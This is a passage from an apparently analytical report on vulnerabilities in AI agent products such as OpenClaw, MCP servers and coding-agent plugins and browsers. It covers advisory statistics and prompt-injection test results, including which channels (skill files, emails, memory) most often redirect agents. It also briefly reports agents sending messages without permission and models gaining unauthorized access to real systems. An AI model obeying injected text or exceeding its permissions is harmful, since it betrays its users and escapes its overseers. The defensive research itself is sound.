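The advisory rate peaked in late February, but commits peaked in May. If new code were driving the count, advisories should have peaked after commits, since flaws take time to find. If people had been searching steadily, discoveries in such a young product should also have kept rising. The advisory peak came soon after OpenClaw became famous, which suggests that attention had much to do with it.

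The credits on the first 73 advisories suggest many separate finders, although Suwansathit and colleagues call the advisories a coordinated audit. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the security firm AISLE found 15 of them with an AI system. The next highest count was 9, and people outside the top six shared 31 credits. Fort, a co-founder of AISLE, has an interest in presenting its results well, but also wrote that very few people had been auditing OpenClaw. Most of AISLE's findings were failures of access control, such as a voice-call feature that let unauthorized callers reach the agent.

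Other automated searches followed. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* reports that the institute's own agent found more than 20 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and related products. On April 17, GitHub's central database added 39 OpenClaw advisories. According to the flyingpenguin post, the credits suggest that one person with an automated tool found them. Many of the credits also name an account called KeenSecurityLab, which is the name of a Tencent research group, so a team may have been involved. Either way, all 39 advisories may come from a single search.

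Automated searching can distort how advisories are distributed across components, as well as their total. A tool that recognises one kind of missing check can report it in every adapter within hours. The count for channel input would then jump, while a component whose flaws the tool can't recognise would appear to have none.

The total also depends on the catalogue. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reported 255 advisories on the project's own page on March 10. The firm VulnCheck had recently listed 170 OpenClaw advisories without a CVE number. In early May, flyingpenguin found 413 CVE records for OpenClaw but only 113 advisories in GitHub's central database. Comparing OpenClaw with another agent would mean little unless both counts came from the same catalogue.

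### Two equally flawed connectors

Suppose the email assistant has connectors for Slack and Teams, each with 5,000 lines and 40 flaws. Researchers spend 100 hours on the Teams connector and 300 on the Slack connector, and every hour gives them a 0.3% chance of finding any particular flaw that remains. Developers repair each flaw as soon as someone finds it. The expected number found is:

flaws found = 40 × (1 − e^(−0.003 × hours))

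| | Teams connector | Slack connector |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of search | 100 | 300 |
| Flaws found | 10.4 | 23.7 |
| Flaws found per 1,000 lines | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Flaws found per 100 hours | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Flaws left | 29.6 | 16.3 |
| Expected in the next 100 hours | 7.7 | 4.2 |

The Slack and Teams connectors started out equally flawed, but the Slack connector is now safer because developers have fixed more of its flaws. Yet it looks more than twice as bad as the Teams connector by both the number and the density of reported flaws. A red team with 100 hours should test the Teams connector, even though it has fewer advisories.

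Dividing by hours only partly solves the problem. It still makes the Slack connector look better than the Teams connector, because more hours were spent on Slack and fewer flaws remain to be found in the later hours. A fair comparison would count the flaws found in the first 100 hours spent on each connector, which would be about 10 for each.

The same formula limits how much search effort can explain, because tripling the hours can at most triple the number of flaws found. If the gateway and the context window had equally many flaws, researchers would have had to search the gateway at least 11 times as hard to find 121 flaws there and only 11 in the context window. That is possible, but about 1.8 times the effort could explain the gap between the gateway's 121 and tool dispatch's 69. Small differences between components are therefore unreliable, and even large ones are uncertain because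 the formula assumes that flaws are equally easy to find everywhere.

### Valid and invalid reports

The OpenClaw project received 1,309 vulnerability reports between January 10 and April 30. It published 535 of them (41%) and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Reports that claimed critical severity were less reliable, and the project published 14 of those 109 (13%) and closed the other 95.

Steinberger blames the incentives, writing that "Every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". Many of the rejected reports described intended functions, such as the agent running commands or plugins executing code. The number of reports is therefore a better measure of attention than of flaws. Steinberger also writes that reports have declined because the developers have made the system safer. That could be true, but a decline in public interest would have the same effect.

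Published advisories are more reliable, but they depend on what the maintainers count as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's security policy assumes one trusted person per agent, so if colleagues share an agent and one uses it to read another's files, the maintainers regard this as expected behaviour. The colleagues may well consider it a vulnerability. Maintainers also have some incentive to close reports, and researchers have an incentive to file them.

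The triage figures do not break down invalid reports by component. If maintainers reject an unusually large share of the reports about one component, for example because it is meant to run commands, its published count will be low partly because of how they define a vulnerability. Developers have also moved functions from OpenClaw's core into plugins, so similar flaws may be counted under different components in different months.

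### What users and developers complained about

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. They used two language models to pick out possible security reports, checked these by hand and kept 162. They also kept 180 of 358 GitHub issues with a security label because these described a concrete concern. They then matched each report to one or more types in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which produced 521 labels.

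Access control was the largest category, with 35% of the labels, followed by exposure of sensitive data (18%) and injection (17%). The advisories show a similar pattern. Of the 446 that Zhang and colleagues analysed, at least 136 (30%) are labelled as failures of authentication, authorization or access control.

The two studies collected their cases differently, so their agreement is encouraging. But they are not independent, because Reddit users read about published vulnerabilities and repeat what they have read. Akhond and colleagues quote one post, about more than 900 exposed gateways, that sounds like a news report. They treat the posts as concerns and do not claim that each describes an exploitable flaw.

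Reddit also has more influence on the combined percentages. Its posts received about two labels each, compared with 1.1 for the GitHub issues, and supplied 63% of the total. One post might mention an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and missing logs. Many of these are choices users made when setting up the agent. Reddit users also wrote more about prompt injection, while the GitHub issues more often described faulty validation in the code.

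Some posts describe failures that an advisory would probably never cover. One user reported that the agent sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another said an agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The study did not measure where or when programmers changed the code, so it can't show whether either kind of failure follows recent changes.

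### A test of churn and age

No published study appears to compare OpenClaw's vulnerabilities with the churn or age of its code. The closest work is Vibe Security Radar, a Georgia Tech project that traces fixes back to the commits that introduced the flaws. The dates of those commits could be used to test code age, but the project examines the commits for signs of AI authorship. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) reports that the researchers could confirm such signs in only about 20 of more than 300 OpenClaw advisories, because most traces of AI tools were gone.

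The data for a churn test already exist in OpenClawBench, a collection Zhang and colleagues built to evaluate automated audit rules. From the 602 published advisories, they removed 130 whose fixes they could not locate and 26 with no suitable source code. For each of the remaining 446, they recorded the files the fix changed, the vulnerable version of those files, the type of weakness, its severity and the publication date.

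A researcher could take OpenClaw's code as it stood on April 1 and record each file's length and its churn over the previous 30 days. A short period is necessary because every file would count as new compared with a version from before November. Security engineers would then mark which files handle outside input and which control powerful operations, without knowing where the later flaws were. The outcome would be the number of vulnerabilities that developers repaired in each file after April 1. OpenClawBench has 217 advisories published from that date on, though developers may have repaired some of these earlier. The model could be:

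log(expected flaws) = a + b × log(lines) + c × log(1 + churned lines) + d × exposed + e × privileged

Each of the last two variables is 1 for files with that property and 0 for others. If c were 0.5, a file with four times the churn would have about twice as many flaws as another file of the same length, exposure and privilege. If c were close to zero and d were large, exposure would predict flaws better than churn. Adding a term for churn in exposed files would show whether churn matters mainly in code that outsiders can reach.

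The researcher would have to leave security repairs out of the churn figures, because repairing past flaws adds churn that would then seem to predict new ones. One sandbox repair added 691 lines and removed 6. Code that developers moved into plugins should keep its original history. The researcher should also repeat the analysis with each family of related flaws counted once, because flaws in the same family, such as the 13 identity flaws, are not independent evidence.

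Search effort is the hardest factor to measure. If the maintainers sorted the 746 invalid reports by component, the counts could indicate where people were looking without directly counting the valid flaws they found. If the effect of churn disappeared after adjusting for these counts, attention to new features would be a likely explanation. The measure is imperfect because some features attract more mistaken reports than others.

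Even a successful model might flag many clean files for review. OpenClaw had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files on June 5. If each of the 446 advisories concerned a different file, fewer than 3% would be vulnerable, a share similar to Firefox's. But many fixes change several files, and some of those files may never have contained the flaw.

A test of code age would be much weaker than a test of churn. On May 15, OpenClaw's oldest code was at most 172 days old. At the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in older programs, that code would have lost only about 11% of its original flaws. With 446 flaws split evenly between old and new code, chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

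Ageing would be easier to detect if OpenClaw's flaws had much shorter lifetimes, which is plausible given how many people searched for them. If the mean lifetime were six months, 172-day-old code would have only about 39% of its original flaws. But researchers would also have had longer to examine older files, so the test would need to measure search effort as well.

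## Vulnerability records and case reports from other agent products

Most OpenClaw advisories described ordinary mistakes, such as a missing identity check, and very few involved the model. But OpenClaw is a single product that grew unusually fast, and records from other projects can show whether the pattern is typical. Reports on individual features also show what goes wrong when vendors add plugins or browsers to their agents.

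### Flaws that need a language model

Ma and colleagues made the most careful count of LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in these components and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then labelled each one, tracing how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation. They judged that 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Of the remaining 116, an attacker could exploit 75 without any action by a model and the other 41 only if a model took part.

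The 41 are 1.4% of all vulnerabilities and 35% of the 116. Neither figure is a good estimate for agent products. Huntr's list includes general machine-learning and computing frameworks, many of which have no language model to exploit, so 1.4% is probably too low. The researchers also left out cases with unclear evidence. Still, in another dataset that Ma and colleagues cite, only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities required a model.

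They sorted the 41 by what happens to the model's output.

| What happens to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| It runs as code or as a formula | 20 |
| It runs as a database query | 7 |
| It selects a tool or fills in the tool's arguments | 7 |
| It appears on screen as web content | 4 |
| Other software parses it or uses it to choose an action | 3 |

Only seven concern the selection or use of tools, which is the main activity of an agent like the email assistant. That is too few to show which tools are most dangerous.

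Databases rated 21 of the 41 (51.2%) as critical. Even if the 41 were a random sample of all such flaws, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%. Ma and colleagues report a higher share of critical cases than among flaws that need no model in the same kind of software, but the size of the gap is uncertain because they give it as 15.5 percentage points in the abstract and 28.8 in the main text.

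The high ratings may also have little to do with the model. Almost half of the 41 let an attacker run code, which often means control of the whole machine. A fairer comparison would be between the ratings of code-execution flaws that need a model and those that don't.

Repairs to the 41 flaws that needed a model changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the 75 that didn't. Every edit for the 41 was in code where the model's output reaches other software. This is weak evidence that vulnerabilities cluster at trust boundaries. It follows largely from how the flaws are defined, since developers will usually repair such a flaw where the model's output does the harm.

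The repairs show more about what makes a boundary hard to secure. LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, ran database queries written by the model without restricting what they could do. An AI repair tool's fix rejected queries containing certain words, which also blocked harmless queries. The developers instead used the database's own permission system to forbid the dangerous operations. The failed repair has the same weakness as OpenClaw's command policy, which also relied on the text of commands.

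Ma and colleagues did not measure how recently anyone had changed the vulnerable code, but they identified the affected and repaired versions for each of the 116 flaws. Others could use these to trace when the flaws entered and test whether they came with new features.

### Bugs that developers report

*When Agents Fail* covers ordinary bugs in agents rather than vulnerabilities. Its 1,268 cases come from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. Stack Overflow supplied 951 of them, and the agent core accounted for 57.1% of the bugs there, followed by tools. The core was also the most common location on GitHub among the bugs that the researchers could locate.

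This ranking isn't adjusted for size, which is one reason not to apply it to security. Another is that people ask for help when something visibly fails, and many vulnerabilities cause no visible failure. Of the Stack Overflow bugs, 60.6% caused a crash.

The study does offer some evidence that change causes ordinary bugs in agents, though much of the change is in other people's code. About 19% of the Stack Overflow bugs involved the libraries used to build the agents, and a missing or incompatible library version caused 62% of those. LlamaIndex alone released more than 140 versions in 2024. If one of these releases breaks the email assistant, its developers have a new bug even though they changed none of their own code.

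Problems with the libraries' limits, or with developers misusing the libraries, also became a larger share of bugs over time. In agents built with LangChain, the most popular framework, the share rose from 25% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. In those built with CrewAI, it rose from 22% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, but few of the cases involved CrewAI (only 12 of the 142 from GitHub commits, for example), so that increase could be due to chance.

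The total number of bug reports, by contrast, fell after 2023. The dataset has fewer than 30 Stack Overflow posts from 2021 and 2022, a peak in 2023 and fewer posts in 2024 and 2025. This decline is not good evidence that agents became more reliable. Agents may have become easier to build, but developers may also have started asking chatbots instead of posting on a forum. The paper also gives contradictory dates for the end of data collection, so the 2025 figure may not cover a full year.

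The mix of bugs also differed between early and later development. Failures to parse the model's output made up 3.6% of bugs on Stack Overflow, where many people are building their first version, and 0.5% on GitHub, where the systems already exist. The paper suggests that developers solve such problems early. Some kinds of bug may therefore quickly become less common as a system matures, while others, such as version conflicts, keep returning.

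### Flaws in MCP servers

MCP servers, which connect an agent to other services, are useful for studying new features because the protocol launched only in November 2024. Three studies from 2026 count vulnerabilities in these servers and report quite different results.

| Study | Where the cases came from | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 119 CVE records, checked for relevance | 24 |
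| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 116 CVE records and the issue pages of 100 projects | 53 |
| Padilla | Tests of 414 servers on the public internet | 68 |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) discarded most of its records because "MCP" also stands for other things. Most of the remaining 24 were rated critical or high severity. The main types were command injection, path traversal and remote code execution, all of which are much older than language models. They occurred in servers, in the clients that connect to them, and in the toolkits that developers use to build both.

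*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) began with almost the same number of CVE records but accepted 35, even though it covered only open-source servers. Different dates and inclusion rules could explain the difference. The researchers also read 147 security-related issues from the projects' GitHub pages and found another 18 valid vulnerabilities. A study that used only CVE records would have missed about a third of the 53 cases.

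Both studies started from flaws that someone had already reported, whereas *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) started from servers, more than 21,000 of which were detectable on the public internet. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed that 640 were in production use, tested 414 of those while they were running, and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. One researcher found more flaws in a month than either catalogue contains, which suggests that the catalogues' contents depend heavily on how much people have searched. The populations differ, though, because the catalogues include software that people run on their own machines.

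Padilla's study reported 68 vulnerabilities across 414 servers. Even if each was in a different server, 346 servers (84%) had no reported flaw, and the share is higher if some servers had several. But a server with no reported flaw may still have one that the tests could not detect.

Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. This isn't always a flaw, because a server that publishes weather forecasts may have no reason to restrict access, and others may use a different login method. Across the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla found 687 tools that could run commands on the host computer without access controls. Those are harder to justify, unless the host is a disposable test system.

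Between two consecutive measurements, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Padilla interprets this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but short-lived experiments and changes of address could produce the same result. It is difficult to test whether these servers become safer with age, because so many disappear before anyone can examine them again.

### Plugins, project settings and built-in browsers

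Case reports give more detail than database entries about how a flaw arose. Four reports from December 2025 to October 2026 cover features that vendors added to coding agents or browsers.

The earliest case involves settings stored in a software project. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets a project specify which MCP servers to use and how to start them. The Hacker News (2025) describes a flaw in the command-line version, which trusted the commands in those settings and ran them at startup without asking the user. Anyone who could alter the settings in a shared project could therefore run commands on another developer's computer. Software has long made the mistake of treating a file from someone else as the user's own instruction, and this flaw was a new form of it.

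The feature's maximum age is also easiest to establish in this case. MCP itself was about 13 months old when the flaw became public, so Codex's support for it could not have been older.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes attacks on several browsers in which an agent reads pages and acts on them for the user. The effects range from false information to data leaks between websites. The firm compares the attacks to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs as part of another website, and cross-site request forgery, in which one site causes the user's browser to send unwanted requests to another.

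One browser defence against such attacks is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. As the University of Washington explains, it keeps an unsafe site in one tab from reaching a bank account open in another. An agent that reads the first tab and can act in the second may carry information between them. The agent therefore provides a way around the policy, even if the policy still works as designed.

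The third case concerns plugins, which coding agents download from their authors' repositories. The marketplace that lists a plugin can record a fingerprint of the approved version, so that a later, malicious version is not installed instead. Sakis (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI failed to check that the version they downloaded was the approved one. Someone with access to the plugin's repository could therefore substitute malicious code, and an agent with automatic updates would install it without any action by the user.

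Three researchers at AIR Security disclosed the flaw on September 17. Their report, *Plugin4Shell*, presents it as a new kind of attack on the AI supply chain, though failing to verify downloaded software is an old mistake. The company sells scanners for agent add-ons, so it benefits from concern about them. But its explanation that only a change to the agent could fix the problem is convincing, because the marketplace had already supplied the right fingerprint.

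Four days after the disclosure, fixed versions of Claude Code and Codex were available, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. How long the flaw lasts will therefore vary widely between products, for reasons unrelated to how quickly anyone wrote the original code.

The last case involves the browsers built into coding tools, which agents use to preview web applications, read documentation and try out interfaces. On October 29, Gal Weizman of Forever Security described five flaws in the browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Microsoft's editor VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. According to KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), each tool had given its browser abilities that a normal browser would never allow a web page to have. Zorz (2026) reports in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor,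 Copilot, Codex* that a single file could read a developer's whole disk in VS Code and Codex. Neither tool had a fix at the time. KIberblick notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, but the company also published technical details that others can check.

| Feature | Disclosed | Trust boundary crossed | Older form of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings in Codex | December 2025 | From a shared project to the developer's computer | Running commands from an untrusted file |
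| Agentic browsers | January 2026 | From one website to another | Weak separation between sites |
| Plugins in four coding agents | September 2026 | From the plugin's repository to the user's computer | Installing software without verifying it |
| Browsers in five coding tools | October 2026 | From a web page to local files or the tool's own functions | Giving untrusted pages too much access |

In all four cases, outsiders could reach something powerful, so exposure and privilege fit well. Each mistake was of a kind programmers already knew about. Recent change also fits, since each case involves an added feature, but that is partly because agent products are so young that almost everything in them is an added feature.

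Learning more from the timing would require knowing when each feature was released and when the faulty code was added. A flaw in the first version of the plugin installer would support the idea that feature work is risky. If programmers introduced the flaw a year later while tidying the code, it would come from a recent change to an old feature.

### The same mistake at several companies

The plugin flaw affected all four agents, and the browser flaws affected all five tools. An earlier investigation by Ari Marzouk had a similar result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, Marzouk spent six months testing code editors and coding assistants with built-in AI agents and found more than 30 vulnerabilities. One general attack chain worked against every major product tested. At least ten products were affected, including Cursor,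 GitHub Copilot and Claude Code.

A single flaw shared by four companies is weaker evidence of a common cause than it appears, because it could also arise by chance. If each company independently has a one-in-five chance of forgetting a particular security check, the probability that all four forget it is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. But researchers can look for many different missing checks. Among 500 of them, an average of about 0.8 would be missing from all four products by chance.

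Coincidence is a much worse explanation for Marzouk's result. With ten products, the same calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 10 million. Coincidence would still be unlikely if 500 different attacks had been tried, so some common cause is very likely.

Researchers also choose which flaws to publicise. After finding a flaw in one agent, they tend to test the others for it. A flaw found in four well-known products gets a name and press coverage, and it draws more attention than a flaw found in only one of them, so case reports make shared flaws look more common than they are.

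The common cause could be shared code. Cursor is based on VS Code, for example, so those two are not fully independent cases, and Microsoft owns both VS Code and GitHub. Companies may also copy each other's designs or follow the same conventions for plugins and settings. Or they may have separately made the same assumption. A built-in browser can reasonably trust the page when developers use it to preview their own applications, but not when an agent opens pages written by strangers. OpenClaw's programmers made a similar mistake when they assumed that only the operator could supply certain inputs.

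Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) attributes all five browser flaws to one architectural defect. The defect is general, because the tools gave their browsers too much access in different ways. The plugin case is closer to a single shared bug, since all four agents omitted the same check.

Local churn, meaning the amount of change in one company's code, does not easily explain either case. The companies presumably edited their plugin installers at different rates, yet all four installers had the flaw, so differences in churn cannot account for it. Churn could still help reviewers find the flaw, because a new plugin installer would rank high in each product's change history, but they could not have used it to identify what was missing.

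Comparing against a product that avoided the flaw would be more informative. If a fifth coding agent verified its plugins correctly, researchers could ask whether its developers had worked more slowly, used a different design or copied a safer installer from an older package manager. Reports on flaws rarely include such a product because they mostly cover products that had the flaw.

### New features without a reported flaw

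The same problem affects individual features. Each case report describes a feature that had a flaw, but nobody counts the new features that had none. Without that count, the reports cannot show how often new features are vulnerable or whether older parts of a product are safer.

Suppose several coding agents together have 20 older components and 100 features added in the past year, and researchers have reported flaws in two of the older components and eight of the new features.

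| | New features | Older components |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 20 |
| With a reported flaw | 8 | 2 |
| Share of all | 8% | 10% |
| Examined by researchers | 40 | 4 |
| Share of those examined | 20% | 50% |

In this invented example, older components have a slightly higher rate of reported flaws than new features, and a much higher rate among those that somebody examined, even though four out of five reports concern new features. With other invented numbers, new features would have the higher rates. Case reports supply only the second row, so we can't tell from them which group has the higher rates. Even the last row would be very uncertain, because only four older components were examined.

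Padilla's survey partly solves this problem because it includes servers in which the tests found nothing. But it covers only one kind of component and does not compare older servers with newer ones. The records that Ma and colleagues collected cover many kinds of software, but only software in which somebody has reported a flaw.

A better study would use release notes to list every feature that several agent products added over a year, along with a set of older components, before looking at any vulnerability records. Researchers would record the exposure and privilege of each feature and component, test each for the same number of hours, and count the flaws, including the cases where they found none.

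A study comparing new features with older components would need a large sample. If 10% of the new features and 5% of the older components had a serious flaw, researchers would need about 430 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single agent product is likely to have that many separate features, so the study would have to combine many products or count smaller units, such as individual tools.

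Case reports are more useful than even a large study to developers who want to know about the next feature they add, because the study would probably show only how dangerous new features are on average. If a company is about to add a plugin installer, the fact that four others failed to verify what they had downloaded is a good reason to test that check first, whatever the overall rate of flaws in new features.

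## Tests of agent behaviour: failures without a faulty line of code

The flaws in plugins and built-in browsers were mistakes in code. LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities are also mistakes in code, even though an attacker needs a model to exploit them. In a behavioural failure, the code works as written, so programmers may find nothing to repair and nothing suspicious in the change history.

An agent's behaviour depends not only on its program code but also on its model, prompt, tool descriptions and permissions. Suppose the description of the email assistant's sending tool reads "Sends a draft that the user has approved", and a developer shortens it to "Sends a draft". The model uses this description to choose a tool, so it may begin to send drafts that the user has never seen. The developer changed only one line of text, so a churn ranking would place the edit near the bottom.

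Switching models, which may also take only a one-line edit, can change how often attacks succeed. The security firm Gray Swan runs a prompt injection test that gives attackers 15 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against the newer Opus 5. Switching from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would have made an agent less safe while changing the same amount of code.

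Users' settings can also change the risk. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that let another extension forge a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. The firm that found the flaw rated it high-severity by default, but critical for anyone who had turned on "Act without asking" mode. The missing check on the click is an ordinary coding mistake, but no developer's change history shows which users turned on the mode. Settings outside the agent also matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfigured test left Claude models connected to the open internet, where they gained unauthorized access to real systems.

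### Counting paths from input to action

Features also combine. Suppose the email assistant reads four kinds of untrusted input (emails, attachments, calendar invitations and chat messages) and can take five powerful actions (sending mail, deleting mail, sharing files, editing the calendar and running commands). If text from any input can influence any action, then:

paths = untrusted inputs × powerful actions = 4 × 5 = 20

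Making web pages a fifth input adds five paths, one to each action, regardless of how much code the change takes. A browser that can also submit forms adds a sixth action.

| Version of the assistant | Inputs | Actions that run without approval | Paths without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Reads web pages | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Reads web pages and submits forms | 5 | 6 | 30 |
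| The same, but two actions need approval | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The count assumes that a single model reads every input and can use every tool. Developers can instead have a separate model without tools read the web pages and restrict its output to a delivery date in a fixed format. A malicious page could then supply a wrong date but could not pass the assistant an instruction to delete mail.

It also assumes that each path works independently of the others. A web page might plant a false note in the agent's memory that leads to a harmful action a week later, so memory can act as another input. The total also depends on how finely one divides the actions. Anthropic notes that browser agents can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, which could count as one action or four.

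Some attack paths are more dangerous than others. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 120 test cases in which an agent does more than 40 turns of normal office work before it meets an attack planted in a skill file, an email or a web page, with 40 cases for each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 55% of the skill cases, 45% of the email cases and 20% of the web cases. The researchers refined the attacks separately for each channel, so differences in attack quality may explain part of the difference. But *ClawGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which attacks through web pages and local files rarely worked against strongly safety-trained models, while attacks through skills and MCP servers often did.

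Failure rates also depend on the action. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to cause a leak, but it never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action. GPT-5.1 did each of these in at least 60% of the relevant cases. The path count therefore gives the number of combinations to test but doesn't predict how many will fail. Developers who weight the paths by test results would have to repeat the tests when they change the model.

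### The same model in different agent programs

Researchers can separate the effect of the agent program from that of the model by running one model in several programs. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 205 high-risk requests to OpenClaw and five products based on it. One of these, KimiClaw, is a hosted service from Moonshot AI, which also develops the Kimi models. The table shows how many requests each combination of program and model carried out.

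| Type of request | Number of requests | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Moving to other computers | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Preparing resources for an attack | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Obtaining credentials | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

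With Kimi K2.5 as the model, OpenClaw carried out 24% of the requests and KimiClaw 41%. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two models in OpenClaw is small enough that it could be.

KimiClaw adds a web terminal, file transfer and a filter that blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, but it still carried out more requests. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because it uses tools more deeply and has looser controls while it runs, which is plausible, but they did not switch individual features on and off to test it. The two products may also have run on machines with different software and network access, which would affect whether an attempt to log in to another computer could succeed.

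The totals also overstate the harm because some requests were ordinary administrative commands, such as listing a computer's network addresses, that an agent's owner might reasonably want it to run. The test mainly measures whether an agent carries out risky instructions, not whether a stranger can give it instructions through an email.

Wei and colleagues tested the second question and found smaller differences between programs. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, a lightweight alternative. Even with 120 cases per program, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The sample may also have been smaller, because some of the percentages for NemoClaw and Nanobot can't come from 40 cases per channel. Switching the model in OpenClaw from Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.1 had a much larger effect, raising the success rate to 75%.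 The two studies therefore give different results on whether the model or the program matters more, and the answer probably depends on which models and programs researchers compare.

NemoClaw is OpenClaw inside a sandbox from Nvidia, so comparing the two is close to testing the same agent with and without a safeguard. The sandbox did not reduce the attacks' success rate. One likely reason is that many of the attacks needed only permitted actions. For example, an attack could succeed by getting a false value into an email draft, and a sandbox that allows the agent to write drafts does not check whether they are true.

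No published trial seems to have tested one agent against the same attacks with and without a single tool. Such a trial would directly test the path count. Researchers could send 100 malicious emails to the email assistant, then send the same emails to a fresh copy that also has the browser. If more of the emails caused a data leak the second time, the browser would have made an existing input more dangerous by giving private data another way out.

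### The same model through different interfaces

Model developers also test one model through several interfaces. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) covers prompt injection against Claude Fable 5.1 in coding, web browsing and computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop. The main safeguard in these tests inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser, a second safeguard checks the model's actions before it takes them.

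| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 without safeguards | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |

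The percentages are shares of all attempts. Coding has the highest, but the tests do not support a fixed ranking of interfaces. The attacks and scenarios differed between interfaces, and other tests give the opposite order. On a larger version of the Gray Swan test, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use and 0.3% in coding. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%.

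Opus 4.6's failures also appear to concentrate in particular scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.822^10, or 86%. The measured rate was still below 79% after 200 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, even though the model and the interface were the same.

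The strength of the attacker can matter more than any of these differences. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan used an attacker it had trained longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically generous to the attacker, because the attacker trained on the scenarios used in the test. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to users. But it shows that a low failure rate, like a low advisory count, may only mean nobody has searched hard enough.

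Fable 5.1's results in coding also depend on a filter that users may never notice. When the filter flags a request as possibly related to hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. Some attacks succeeded against it, but none succeeded in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 answered. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8, since the filter may have sent it the more aggressive attacks. If Anthropic adjusts the filter, a coding agent's behaviour could change even if its developers' code and chosen model stay the same.

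Better safeguards can also lower the attack success rate while the model and interface stay the same. Anthropic tested its browser extension with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per setting. Attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Without safeguards, the rate was 13.8% for both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, so a new model version doesn't always change the risk, at least as measured by one kind of attack.

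### Six agents and twenty researchers

Prepared attacks can miss failures that nobody thought of in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used a more open-ended test. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, and access to email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

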